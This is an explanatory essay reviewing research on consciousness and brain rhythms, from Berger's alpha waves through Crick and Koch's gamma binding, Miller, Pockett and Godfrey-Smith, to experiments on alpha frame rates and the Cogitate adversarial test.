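Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, used matched conditions to test self-control. They overlaid two sets of stripes, one tilted left and one tilted right, and asked people which was stronger. Accuracy depended on how much stronger one set was than the other, but confidence depended mostly on the strength of the chosen set. Strengthening both sets made people more confident without making them more accurate.

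In the first experiment, 24 students had to press a key quickly for one tilt and hold back for the other. Their average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.42 with the stronger stripes and 2.17 with the weaker ones. They were also more ready to press the key when the stripes were stronger, but no better at pressing and holding back correctly. In another experiment, higher confidence didn't help students prepare for an upcoming task. Moving dots gave the same results as stripes.

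Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016) tested memory in the same way in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*. Fifteen people looked at striped patches that differed in strength but were equally easy to judge, and again they were more confident about the stronger ones. They then had to remember the tilt of a patch for seven seconds. Their d′ was 1.32 for the stronger patches and 1.33 for the weaker ones, and the data were about ten times as likely if confidence had no effect as if it had the effect the experimenters considered plausible. When people had to remember three patches, the evidence against a benefit was only about two to one.

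These are the most direct tests we have of whether awareness helps once performance is equal, and they found almost no benefit. But they are seriously limited, because everyone could see the patches to some extent and confidence differed between conditions by only a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. Samaha and colleagues add that confidence might still help when people have to rearrange what they remember and not just retain it, for example when putting letters in alphabetical order.

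Confidence may also be a poor guide to experience. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, found that confidence reports do not always track changes in experience. Kim and Chong raise a related objection to Lau and Passingham's design. People in the two conditions were equally good at judging the shape, but they may have been aware of different things, such as how long the shape was visible before the mask. If so, the experiment compared two different experiences rather than greater and lesser awareness of the shape.

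### Rosenthal's conclusion

Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, doubts that mental states, including thoughts and desires, are more useful when they are conscious. He holds that a mental state is conscious when we have a further thought that we are in that state. On this view, the state can have its effects without the further thought. For example, a desire for a drink can send you to the kitchen whether or not you notice the desire.

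In an online exchange (Rosenthal and Harnad, 2012), Rosenthal suggested that consciousness is a by-product that came with other useful developments, some of which involve language. Harnad also denies that consciousness is an adaptation, but he disagreed with Rosenthal about whether a feeling can be unfelt.

The matched experiments fit Rosenthal's view, since people became more confident about what they saw without doing better. But his theory leaves room for a benefit that the experiments didn't test. A thought about our own mental state could, for instance, let us warn somebody that we aren't sure what we saw. Even if mental states can work without such thoughts, the thoughts could still be useful.

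The experiments on reward learning seem to count against Rosenthal, because people failed to learn from symbols they didn't see. He can answer that masking a symbol weakens the perception itself, and not only the thought about it. The same flaw therefore weakens the strongest evidence against his view. His case would be stronger if researchers could weaken the thought without weakening the perception.

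Kim and Chong accept that consciousness and our abilities usually go together, but point out that the abilities might make consciousness possible. For example, having enough good information to recognise a face might make us conscious of it. If so, finding that people do better with what they consciously see wouldn't show that being conscious of it made them do better.

### What a perfect experiment would leave open

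Suppose an experimenter solved all these problems. People receive equally strong signals in two conditions, differ only in whether they report seeing a symbol, and learn only from the symbols they report. This would show that whatever allows people to report a symbol also allows them to learn from it. Reporting and learning are both uses of information, so the result would be about access. It would leave open whether experience is the same thing as access or accompanies it without helping anyone learn.

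If people learned equally well in both conditions, we still couldn't conclude that experience is useless. On Block's view, the woman in conversation heard the pneumatic drill before she noticed it. People who say they didn't see a symbol might similarly have had an experience of it that they couldn't report. In that case both conditions would have included experience, and the experiment wouldn't have tested learning without it.

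To separate the effects of experience from those of information, we would need people who have the information without the experience. Block imagined a patient with "superblindsight", who would know what was in the blind part of the visual field without being asked to guess. The knowledge would simply come to mind, as the answer to a question might, without any visual experience. Such a patient could reach for a glass of water there, and comparing them with someone who sees normally would tell us much more about what visual experience adds. Block didn't think any such patient existed.

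## Which theories tie consciousness to a brain rhythm, and what do they claim?

Comparing what people do with seen and unseen symbols doesn't show what in the brain determines whether a person sees a symbol. For about a century, some researchers have suspected that brain rhythms are involved. They disagree about which rhythm matters, what it does, and whether it accompanies experience, helps to produce it, or is the experience itself.

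### Berger's search for psychic energy

Hans Berger was looking for psychic energy when he found the alpha rhythm. In 1893, as a young army volunteer, he fell with his horse under a gun carriage and thought he was about to die. That evening his father sent a telegram asking if he was well, because Berger's sister had felt certain he had had an accident. *The History of EEG Hans Berger* (La Vaque, 1999) traces his lifelong interest in mind and brain to this episode. More than forty years later, he still believed he had sent his sister his thoughts by telepathy.

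Berger took many of his ideas from the Danish physiologist Alfred Lehmann, who had conjectured that the brain converts chemical energy into heat, electricity and a third, "psychic" form. If energy is always conserved, scientists should be able to work out how much goes into thinking, and Berger tried to do so. *Hans Berger's long path to the EEG*, a chapter on his research, quotes a calculation in which an hour of mental effort used about 1,200 metre-kilograms of psychic energy, an average of a little over three watts.

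Berger found that the EEG waves he recorded changed with what people were doing, though the EEG never measured psychic energy. In his first report, in 1929, he wrote that alpha waves seemed to shrink during hard mental work, while smaller, faster waves, which he later named beta, became more common. He noticed this especially in his son Klaus.

Berger believed that mental processes were real, were distinct from bodily ones and had effects of their own. He described the waves he recorded as the bodily "attendant effects" of mental processes, not as thoughts themselves. In the terms used here, he was looking for a neural correlate.

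### Alpha waves as a shutter

Signals from the eyes reach the brain continuously, so the brain has to sort out which of them belong to the same moment. One idea, from the 1950s, is that we perceive in separate moments, like the frames of a film. In 1981 the neuroscientist Francisco Varela and his colleagues connected these frames with the alpha rhythm in *Perceptual framing and cortical alpha rhythm*.

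In one version of the idea, cells in the visual system respond readily during one part of each alpha cycle and poorly during another, so the rhythm works like a camera shutter. If your alpha rhythm runs at 10 cycles a second, each frame lasts 100 milliseconds. Two lights that flash 40 milliseconds apart should then seem simultaneous if both flashes fall within one frame, and one after the other if a new frame begins between them. When the flashes come at random points in the cycle, a new frame will begin between them 40% of the time.

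Alpha rhythms vary in speed from person to person, so the idea predicts that people with faster rhythms will separate the same two flashes more often. Someone with 13 cycles a second would have frames of about 77 milliseconds and should separate them 52% of the time, while someone with 8 cycles a second would have frames of 125 milliseconds and should separate them only 32% of the time.

Crick and Koch (2003) proposed a looser version, in which vision is a series of still snapshots with motion "painted" on them, much as a photograph of a runner in mid-stride can suggest movement. They thought this might explain why people judge speed well but notice acceleration poorly. Each snapshot could contain only one steady speed, so a change of speed would show up only as a difference between snapshots. They said the length of a snapshot might be related to the alpha rhythm or the slower delta rhythm,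 but they knew of no evidence for a regular clock in the brain and expected the lengths to vary.

If either version is right, a rhythm helps determine when we experience things and which things we experience together. But it wouldn't follow that the rhythm is the experience.

### Gamma waves and the binding problem

Crick and Koch are better known for an earlier proposal about a faster rhythm, which they introduced to solve the binding problem. Different areas of the cortex specialise in different features. In the macaque monkey, whose visual system resembles ours, one area responds mainly to motion and another to colour and shape, and there may be two dozen visual areas. The brain could not have a separate cell for every object we might see, because there are too many possible combinations of colour, shape, position and movement.

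When you see a red square beside a green circle, cells that respond to red, green, squares and circles all become active. The same cells would become active if you saw a green square beside a red circle, so the brain needs some way to mark which colour goes with which shape.

In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg suggested that cells might do this by firing at the same time. At 40 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. The cells for "red" and "square" could fire together at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and the cells for "green" and "circle" at about 12, 37 and 62. All four groups would be equally active, and their timing would show what belonged together. Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and their colleagues found cells in the visual cortex of cats that fired together in this way, even when several millimetres apart (Ahmed and Cash, 2013, *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized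 EEG*). The cells' firing was more closely synchronized when one long bar moved past than when two separate bars did.

Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, credit Crick and Koch with being the first to connect binding explicitly with a theory of consciousness. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, suggested that we become aware of an object in the following way:

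1. Attention selects a place in the scene that stands out from its surroundings.
2. Feedback signals, perhaps by way of the thalamus, make the cells that respond to the object there fire in step, at about 40 cycles a second.
3. Signals that reach a cell together have more effect on it than the same number of scattered signals, so this group of cells influences the rest of the brain more than others do.
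4. The object enters working memory, which holds a few things for some seconds.

Crick and Koch were attracted to the idea that the oscillations themselves switch on working memory, but admitted that no experiment supported it. The idea would help explain why we can attend to only a few things at once, since perhaps only a few separate oscillations can exist together. But we seem to see more than the one or two objects we are attending to, so they tentatively suggested that we also have a very brief "fleeting awareness" of the rest of the scene, which doesn't need binding by oscillations.

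Crick and Koch left the nature of experience aside and declined to define consciousness. They thought arguments about its function were "probably premature", since it is odd to worry about the function of something when we don't know what it is. But they did suggest that it presents the results of the brain's computations, a use of information that mostly concerns access. They also supposed that evolution had favoured brains whose cells could synchronise their firing quickly, which would explain the speed of binding but not why binding should involve any feeling.

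By 2003 Crick and Koch had changed their minds about gamma. They no longer thought synchronized firing was a "sufficient condition" for the neural correlate of consciousness, so cells could fire in step without producing the matching experience. They now described groups of cells, or "coalitions", that compete with each other, and said we are conscious of whatever the winning coalition represents. Firing in step might help a new coalition win, but an established one might not need it. Synchrony might also be unnecessary if you saw a single bar in an otherwise empty field, because there might be no competition. They now thought colour and shape belong together when the cells for them are in the same coalition.

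Crick and Koch also gave a clearer account of what consciousness is for. The brain has many fast, unconscious routines for particular situations, which they called "zombie modes" (not the zombies of philosophy). An animal would need a vast number of these to deal with everything it might meet, unless it also had a slower system that could think and plan. This function belongs to the conscious system as a whole and doesn't depend on any particular rhythm.

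### Llinás's loops

Even if synchrony joins red to square, many groups of cells may be firing in step at any moment, and we notice only some of what they represent. According to McGill University's online introduction *Neuronal Assemblies and Synchronization of Brain Activity*, the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás took up this problem in the 1990s.

Llinás's answer involved the thalamus, which passes most sensory signals to the cortex and receives signals back, forming loops. He proposed that two sets of these loops work together at around 40 cycles a second. One runs through parts of the thalamus that deal with particular senses and carries the content of an experience, such as a sound. The other runs through parts that connect widely with the cortex and reflects the overall state of the brain. When signals from both reach the same cortical cells at the same time, the cells respond strongly.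 A refrigerator might keep the loops for sound active all evening, but on this account we would hear its hum only when those loops were in step with the wider ones.

*Motor Primacy and the Organization of Neuronal Networks*, the opening of Llinás's book *I of the Vortex*, explains how nerve cells synchronize. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane can rise and fall by itself, from less than once to more than forty times a second. An incoming signal is more likely to make the cell fire if it arrives near a peak. Cells with matching rhythms can therefore communicate easily, and they can also bring each other into the same rhythm. Llinás compares them to cicadas, which start chirping separately and end up in unison.

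Llinás also has an evolutionary account, unlike most of the other theorists here. He thinks that the mind evolved in animals that move, because they need to predict what will happen next, and that thinking is movement that evolution has turned inwards. When your back itches, you have an image of where the itch is and an urge to scratch it before you move. The image also has to suit what you are already doing. For example, a dog with one leg in the air should not try to scratch with another.

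He makes a stronger claim about how the mind relates to the brain than Crick and Koch do. He compares the brain's electrical activity to a storm and says that in networks of nerve cells this activity "is the mind". But he doesn't think all of this activity is conscious, because the brain is also electrically active during dreamless sleep, anaesthesia and some epileptic seizures, when he thinks there is no awareness. So he identifies the mind with certain states of the whole brain, not with the 40-cycle rhythm alone.

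### Miller's travelling waves

Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at the Picower Institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts from a different problem, which is how the brain brings the right cells together within a fraction of a second. Many cells in the front of the cortex have several jobs and belong to several networks, and changing the connections between them takes too long. According to the institute, Miller argued in a lecture in November 2025 that brain waves organise these cells.

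Miller thinks that slower waves carry our goals and the rules we are following, while gamma waves carry information from the senses. He calls the slower ones alpha and beta waves, but the range he gives, 15 to 35 cycles a second, is above the usual alpha band. The slower waves hold down gamma activity in some patches of cortex and let it rise in others, like a stencil. If a waiter has told you today's specials, your cortex holds them in memory. When you want to recall them, it can relax the beta waves over the relevant patches so that gamma waves can retrieve the list.

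The waves also travel across the cortex, and Miller thinks they perform calculations when they meet. If one wave has a height of 3 units and another a height of 2, their sum at a given point can be anything from −5 to 5, depending on where each wave is in its cycle. A digital computer would need several steps to add two such numbers, but waves add them by overlapping. The waves may also affect cells through their electric fields, without using the connections between cells.

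The Picower Institute also describes the 2026 paper in which Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy set out the theory. They say consciousness "emerges when" the waves bring the cortex into an organised state that links activity across it. Smaller patterns can do useful work without our being aware of them. For example, we don't have to keep listening for thunder, but if it comes we become conscious of it and can decide whether to fetch a raincoat. They rely partly on evidence that three different anaesthetics disrupt the waves in similar ways. Miller says his group still has to look for direct evidence that the waves calculate.

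Miller also thinks that consciousness is useful for flexibility and planning, which need a unified picture of the situation. He and his colleagues add that waves organise information efficiently, so it would be surprising if evolution had not used them. This plausibly explains why brains would have waves that compute, but experience could still be a by-product of those waves.

### Pockett's electromagnetic field

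Moving electric charges in the brain create an electromagnetic field. In *The Nature of Consciousness* (2000), Susan Pockett, a neurophysiologist in New Zealand, proposed that consciousness is "identical with certain spatiotemporal patterns in the electromagnetic field". She acknowledged that no other researcher in the field accepted this at the time.

Pockett (2023), in *What are Conscious Sensations?*, explicitly asks what sensations are, rather than what they correlate with. Pockett argues that the experience of a sound or a colour is a pattern in the electromagnetic field across the sensory areas of the cortex, in the same way that lightning is an electric discharge.

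The theory also offers an explanation for why most brain activity is unconscious. Many of the cortex's large cells have long branches that lie side by side. When signals reach the tops of these branches together, the small fields they create add up to a large one. Incoming sensory signals first reach a middle layer of the cortex, where star-shaped cells have branches pointing in every direction, so their fields mostly cancel out. The signals produce a strong pattern only after they have travelled to other areas and returned to the top layer. This would explain why an experience follows the event that causes it by roughly a tenth of a second or more.

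Pockett thinks that experience comes in frames of about 100 milliseconds, which is close to the length of an alpha cycle. But the theory identifies experience with the shape of the electromagnetic field, not with how often it repeats. Two fields that both rise and fall 10 times a second would be different experiences if they had different shapes.

As with other identity claims, experience would have effects that natural selection could favour, since electromagnetic fields act on nerve cells. Pockett concludes that the right field pattern would be conscious whatever produced it, so a suitable machine could generate an experience without being anything like a brain. It is hard to see how anyone could check this prediction unless the field acted on a person who could then tell us about the experience.

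### Godfrey-Smith's "part of the story"

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, makes a more cautious claim. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (IAI News, March 2026), he distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. Nerve cells produce spikes, which are sudden electrical discharges, and then release chemicals that make other cells more or less likely to spike. The brain also has slower, more diffuse rhythms, in which charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of many cells. He argues that these rhythms are partly distinct from the spikes and that each affects the other.

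He admits that the rhythms might do nothing important. They could be like the hum of an old computer, or they could help control the brain's activity without contributing to what anyone feels. But he thinks they probably matter. Bees, flies and octopuses have brain rhythms similar to ours, and theirs also change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention. He doesn't think having a rhythm is enough for consciousness, since jellyfish-like animals have simple rhythms and are probably not conscious.

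Godfrey-Smith's most speculative suggestion is that the brain's large rhythms have the right "shape" to explain our many-sided experience. He doubts some scientists' claim that we are conscious of only one thing at a time. While you read, you may also be aware of your mood, how tired you are, the sound of traffic and the feel of the chair. He calls all of this together your "experiential profile". The rhythms go on all the time, and many influences can alter them at once. This is only an analogy, though. A pond's surface also responds to wind, rain and fish at the same time, so the similarity doesn't show that the rhythms explain experience.

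He then asks why engineers couldn't add rhythms to an AI system. A program can model a rhythm by calculating how the voltages would change. But in a brain the rhythm is a physical movement of particles, which acts on the surrounding cells and depends on their sizes and shapes. Nothing in the computer has to rise and fall in that way. An artificial brain with such rhythms would need a new kind of hardware, with parts that have something like cell membranes.

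A functionalist could reply that it depends on what we are modelling. A program that models a storm doesn't get anything wet, but a program that plays chess does play chess. If the brain's rhythms matter only because of how they organise information, a program might organise it in the same way, and the missing particles wouldn't matter. Godfrey-Smith answers that we can't separate a system's organisation from its material so easily, because what it does inside depends on what it is made of. He doesn't think two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, yet differ in whether they were conscious. So he and the functionalist disagree partly about whether a computer could ever do everything a brain does.

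The editors' summary above the published version, *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, makes a much stronger claim than the essay. It presents animal research as suggesting that consciousness "arises" from electrical oscillations, while Godfrey-Smith says oscillations may be just one of several biological features that matter.

### How strong are the claims?

The table sorts these claims by strength. A component is something that contributes to consciousness without being the whole of it.

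| Author | What they say | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Berger | Brain waves are "attendant effects" of mental processes | Correlate |
| Crick and Koch, 1990 | Consciousness is "correlated with a special type of activity" | Correlate |
| Crick and Koch, 2003 | Firing in step can "assist a nascent coalition" | Component |
| Varela and colleagues | Alpha cycles are linked to the frames of perception | Component, at most |
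| Godfrey-Smith | Oscillations are "part of the story" | Component |
| Miller | When waves unify the cortex, "you get consciousness" | Cause |
| Llinás | The brain's electrical activity "is the mind" | Identity, but not with one rhythm |
| Pockett | Consciousness is "identical with" certain field patterns | Identity |

Crick and Koch are hard to place because their wording varies. In 1990 they wrote both that consciousness is correlated with a kind of activity and that it corresponds to that activity. In 2003 they wrote of the activity that produces it. Miller is also hard to place, because "emerges" can mean more than one thing. Ice emerges when water molecules lock into place, but it is nothing more than the locked molecules. Miller could likewise mean that consciousness is the organised state of the cortex, although "you get consciousness" sounds more like cause and effect.

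Pockett points out a similar change in the work of Giulio Tononi, whose theory is about integrated information, not rhythms. In 2004 Tononi wrote that consciousness "corresponds to" the brain's capacity to integrate information, and by 2008 he was saying that it "is" integrated information.

Of these authors, Pockett asserts an identity most plainly, and Llinás comes next. Neither says that experience is a rhythm of a particular speed. A web search for the exact words "consciousness is an alpha rhythm" found nobody who asserts it. That sentence is a schematic example that combines Pockett's kind of claim with the rhythm that Varela and his colleagues studied.

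## What do brain rhythms do, and how closely do they follow consciousness?

If experience were an alpha rhythm, the two would always occur together, and a change in one would be a change in the other. Researchers have recorded alpha for a hundred years, so there is plenty of data to test this against, but most of them were studying what the rhythm does rather than experience. They have suggested that it does very little, that it quiets parts of the brain a person isn't using, or that it sets the timing of perception.

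### Idling or quieting

Adrian and Matthews thought that an undisturbed patch of cortex produces alpha. Ten years later Adrian found that the rhythm over the visual areas was stronger when people listened to speech than when they looked at something. Jensen and Bonnefond quote his conclusion that alpha "fills those parts of the cortex which is for the moment unemployed".

The idea that alpha is a sign of idling lasted until the late 1990s, when researchers began to record the rhythm while people were remembering things. In 1999 Wolfgang Klimesch reported that alpha was stronger when people held ten items in mind than when they held five. If alpha reflects idling, it should weaken as the brain works harder. But the visual areas have little to do while someone remembers a list, so perhaps they idled more deeply as the rest of the brain got busier.

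Researchers tested this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active nerve cells. While people were remembering, they saw distracting images at predictable moments. They did better on the trials in which alpha had risen just before the distraction. If alpha only reflected idling, it would not be expected to rise at exactly that moment, so Jensen and Bonnefond conclude that the brain uses alpha to keep out interfering signals.

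The biggest wave in a healthy waking EEG is a sign of cells doing less. If ten thousand cells fire often but at different times, their currents mostly cancel, and an electrode on the scalp picks up almost nothing. If other cells briefly silence them all every 100 milliseconds, they fire less but pause together, and the shared pauses appear on the scalp as a wave of ten cycles a second. Jensen and Bonnefond call this periodic silencing pulsed inhibition.

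The quieting can be local. When people attend to something on their left, alpha falls on the right side of the brain, which handles the left half of what we see, and rises on the left side. People are also more likely to miss a faint flash when alpha is strong.

Some of these misses may come from how people answer. In several studies, people with weak alpha were more likely to say "yes" whether or not there was anything to see. Perhaps weak alpha makes the visual areas so excitable that people have a faint experience of light when the screen is blank. Or perhaps their experience stays the same and only their answers change. We can't tell which from the recordings.

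### Does alpha set the frame rate?

On the shutter theory, two flashes look like one if they fall within the same alpha cycle, or frame. A frame lasts about 83 milliseconds in someone whose alpha rhythm runs at 12 cycles a second, and 125 in someone whose rhythm runs at 8. If the first flash starts a new frame, two flashes 100 milliseconds apart should look separate to the person with the faster rhythm and like one to the person with the slower rhythm.

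The prediction is less clear-cut if the flashes come at random points in the cycle. The table shows how often a new frame would begin between the flashes in that case.

| Gap between flashes | 12 cycles a second | 8 cycles a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 24% | 16% |
| 40 milliseconds | 48% | 32% |
| 60 milliseconds | 72% | 48% |
| 100 milliseconds | 100% | 80% |

With a gap of 100 milliseconds between flashes, the slower person would still see two flashes four times out of five. The difference between the two people is largest at a gap of about 83 milliseconds, but neither would see two flashes every time at the gaps researchers usually test.

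Jason Samaha and Bradley Postle tested the theory in 2015. They mixed single and double flashes in equal numbers, and made the single flashes last as long as the double ones so that nobody could tell them apart by how long the light was on. Each person's threshold was the gap at which they were right 75% of the time. Someone who always recognised a single flash, and saw a double flash as double half the time, would score 75%. The shutter theory therefore puts the threshold at half a cycle, which is 42 milliseconds for the faster person and 63 for the slower one.

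Samaha and Romei say in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception* that adults usually need a gap of 40 to 60 milliseconds to tell two flashes from one. That is about half an alpha cycle, which is consistent with the alpha rhythm setting the limit, but any process that blurred vision over about that time would fit equally well.

The better evidence is that people with faster alpha rhythms had lower thresholds, as predicted, with a correlation of about −0.5. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly.) People also did better on trials when their own alpha was faster just before the flashes.

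Steffen Buergers and Uta Noppeney found neither effect in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding* (2022). They tested 20 people over several days, showing them one or two flashes with no sound, one sound or two sounds. The speed of alpha made no difference to how well people told one flash from two, or to which answer they preferred.

In 2024 Samaha and Vincenzo Romei pooled 27 experiments, including that one, and estimated the correlation at 0.46, with a likely range of 0.39 to 0.53. Every experiment's average result was in the predicted direction. Squaring 0.46 gives about 0.21, so the speed of alpha would account for roughly a fifth of the variation between people.

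Samaha ran the 2015 experiment and Romei had published several of the others, so both men had a stake in the answer. They found a few surprisingly large effects that might reflect a preference among journals for positive results. The estimate fell to 0.31 when they counted all 75 reported correlations separately instead of averaging within each experiment. Buergers and Noppeney had reported 27 of the 75, so this method gave their 20 volunteers a lot of weight.

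Attempts to repeat the 2015 experiment have had mixed results. *Alpha-band oscillations and visual temporal resolution* reproduced only some of the findings, and concluded that the link might be very small and might appear only with particular flashes. It also found no link in another test, which measured how fast a light had to flicker before it looked steady.

Three earlier studies did find that people with faster alpha could see faster flicker. But those studies included patients with hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The disorder slows alpha and impairs flicker perception, so it could have produced the correlation by itself.

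Differences in how steadily people judge the flashes may explain some of the failures. Samaha and Romei describe another replication in which the correlation broke down once the researchers included people whose answers varied a lot from trial to trial. The critical review *Alpha oscillations and temporal binding windows in perception* still calls the evidence contentious, noting that researchers have analysed their recordings in very different ways and that many of their experiments allow more than one interpretation.

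The newest large experiment, reported by Romei and Tarasi (2026) in *Alpha frequency shapes perceptual sensitivity by modulating optimal phase likelihood*, used a different task. People looked for faint grey circles in a checkerboard that appeared for 59 milliseconds. The analysis included data from 116 of the 125 people tested. They were right 76% of the time on the third of trials when their alpha was fastest and 72% on the third when it was slowest. Their d′ was also higher when alpha was fastest, at 1.65 against 1.46, so they were not just readier to say "yes".

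Romei and Tarasi suggest that people see better at some points in the alpha cycle than at others, and that a faster rhythm gets through more of the cycle while the picture is on the screen. That is plausible, but the difference in speed was tiny. Alpha averaged 11.35 cycles a second before correct answers and 11.30 before wrong ones, a difference of less than half a millisecond per cycle. Averages can hide larger differences on particular trials, but if the brain processed images in frames at these speeds, the average change would have almost no effect.

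There are other reasons to doubt the shutter. In *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024) tested 79 healthy people and 121 people with schizophrenia on images followed by a mask after a gap longer than one alpha cycle. They found that the speed of alpha affects more than the ability to separate events in time. In *The compositional nature of the human alpha rhythm*, Pascucci (2026) argues that a person's alpha speed depends on the mixture of three separate components rather than being a single quantity. These components come from different parts of the cortex and change differently with age.

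So alpha and the timing of vision are probably modestly linked, but the link need not come from a shutter. According to Jensen and Bonnefond, the speed of alpha depends on how quickly certain receptors on nerve cells respond. Quicker receptors might also keep signals from the eyes distinct. In that case, a fast alpha rhythm would be a sign of fast vision without causing it. Jensen and Bonnefond treat the quieting account as well supported and the timing account as unsettled.

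### Strong alpha without much experience

Whichever account is right, alpha matches experience poorly. It shrinks when there is something to look at, so a person's visual areas usually show less alpha while they watch fireworks than while they sit with their eyes closed. If visual experience were the alpha rhythm in those areas, we would expect the reverse.

People with closed eyes are still conscious, and may be daydreaming, so alpha might accompany being awake in general, even if it doesn't accompany seeing. Anaesthesia is harder to reconcile with this idea. Jensen and Bonnefond report that high doses of propofol, a common anaesthetic, make people lose consciousness and also produce an alpha rhythm over the front of the head. In one computer model, the drug disrupts the parts of the thalamus that help generate the usual rhythm at the back of the head, and sets off an alpha rhythm in parts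 that connect with the front.

An alpha rhythm can therefore be present when consciousness seems to be absent. A defender of the identity claim might say that some anaesthetised patients are dreaming, but all of them would have to be dreaming whenever the frontal rhythm appeared. The defender might instead say that only the rhythm at the back of the brain counts. But then experience is not simply an alpha rhythm, and the defender would have to explain why the rhythm's location, or the cells that produce it, should matter.

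In sleep, too, two rhythms can have the same speed but be different processes. During one stage of non-REM sleep, the brain produces spindles, which are short bursts of 11 to 16 cycles a second. These partly overlap the alpha band, but they come from a different circuit, and researchers no longer think they are the same thing as alpha.

The band doesn't fit every stage of human life either. In babies and toddlers, the rhythm at the back of the head runs at about 6 to 9 cycles a second, and it reaches the adult range only in the early teens. Hardly anyone would conclude that a baby with a rhythm of 6 cycles a second has no experience. It is more natural to say the baby has a slower version of the same rhythm, but then the frequency can't be what makes the baby conscious.

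### Gamma and the Cogitate test

Gamma looks more promising because it tends to rise in active parts of the brain. In 2025 a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of two theories that predict gamma activity during conscious perception. Supporters of both theories helped design the test and agreed in advance what would count as failure. Researchers with no commitment to either theory collected and analysed the data.

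*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that tested Dehaene's version of global workspace theory and Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is the power of a network to affect itself. The experiment had 256 participants. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, was used for 120 of them, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) for 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

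Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures were easy to see, unlike the masked symbols in many other experiments. Participants had to watch for a few particular targets, but the most important analyses used pictures irrelevant to the task, so that brain activity from looking for targets or pressing a button would not confuse the results.

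The two theories made different predictions about synchrony:

- On integrated information theory, areas that recognise faces or objects should stay in step with the earliest visual areas, in the gamma band, for as long as the person sees the picture.
- On global workspace theory, the recognition areas should briefly fall into step with the prefrontal cortex, in the gamma or beta band, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears.

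The researchers measured synchrony by checking whether the waves in two places kept a constant relationship within their cycles. They found some between the recognition areas and the earliest visual areas, but it ended within about three quarters of a second and occurred at 2 to 25 cycles a second, well below gamma. The brain's immediate reaction to the picture's appearance explained most of it. The electrodes inside the skull showed no synchrony with the prefrontal cortex at the predicted time.

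People who look at a face for a second and a half see it the whole time. If synchrony lasts for only half that time, seeing the face can't consist of synchrony, though synchrony might help the experience start.

The test has limits. Only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, because surgeons place electrodes where the patients need them. For gamma synchrony at the back of the brain, the electrode data were only about one to five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Ferrante and colleagues also tried a second measure, which identifies places where the strength of activity rises and falls together. It showed brief gamma links, including links with the prefrontal cortex at about the right time for global workspace theory. Because this measure was exploratory, its results are weaker evidence than those of the planned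 tests.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the results show more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. That may be too generous to the theories, since their supporters agreed to the measurements beforehand.

The experiment did not directly test Crick and Koch's 1990 proposal, and Ferrante and colleagues note that a theory based on synchrony need not share the prediction that failed. Koch was one of the researchers who published the results. Brief synchrony at the start of an experience would fit the view he and Crick held by 2003, that firing in step may help a new coalition of cells win out over competing ones. But on the main measure, the synchrony was outside the gamma band.

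Reports about "gamma" can also mislead, because fast activity isn't always a rhythm, just as hail on a roof makes plenty of fast sound without a beat. Ferrante and colleagues used the strength of activity at 70 to 150 cycles a second as a sign of how much nearby cells were firing. This activity did last as long as the picture at 25 of the 657 electrodes towards the back of the brain. That fits the idea that sustained firing accompanies seeing, which doesn't require the cells to fire in rhythm.

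### Changing a rhythm to see what happens

The evidence so far is correlational, so brain rhythms might still be only a by-product, like the hum of Godfrey-Smith's old computer. Researchers can test this by changing a rhythm and seeing whether anything else changes.

Researchers can alter a brain rhythm by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp at a frequency close to the rhythm's own. Romei and two colleagues used this method to study an illusion in which people often see two flashes when a single flash comes with two beeps, provided the second beep follows within about 100 milliseconds. In *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, they first tested 22 volunteers and found that people with longer alpha cycles experienced the illusion over longer gaps between beeps, with a correlation of 0.70.

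When they then applied the current at a frequency slower than a person's own alpha, the illusion persisted across longer gaps between the beeps, while at a faster frequency it occurred only with shorter gaps. In 2017, Minami and Amano used the same technique on a moving border that seems to jitter, and were able to speed up or slow down the jitter.

These are the best reasons to think alpha affects what people experience, but they are not conclusive. A current strong enough to change a rhythm also acts on the cells that produce it. The change in the cells' firing might alter both the rhythm and perception, without the rhythm itself affecting perception.

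In 2019 Robert Reinhart and John Nguyen gave people in their sixties and seventies 25 minutes of this kind of stimulation, aimed at the front and side of the brain and tuned to each person's theta rhythm, which is slower than alpha. Those brain areas became better synchronised, and the participants' working memory improved and stayed better for at least 50 minutes after the current stopped. If this is right, rhythms help distant parts of the brain to work together. But working memory keeps information available for use, so the result is about access.

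Nobody in these experiments stopped having experiences. The current affected when people saw something, or how much they remembered, which supports the claim that rhythms contribute to perception and thought. To support the claim that experience is a rhythm, or that a rhythm produces it, researchers would need to remove the rhythm while changing the brain's other activity as little as possible.

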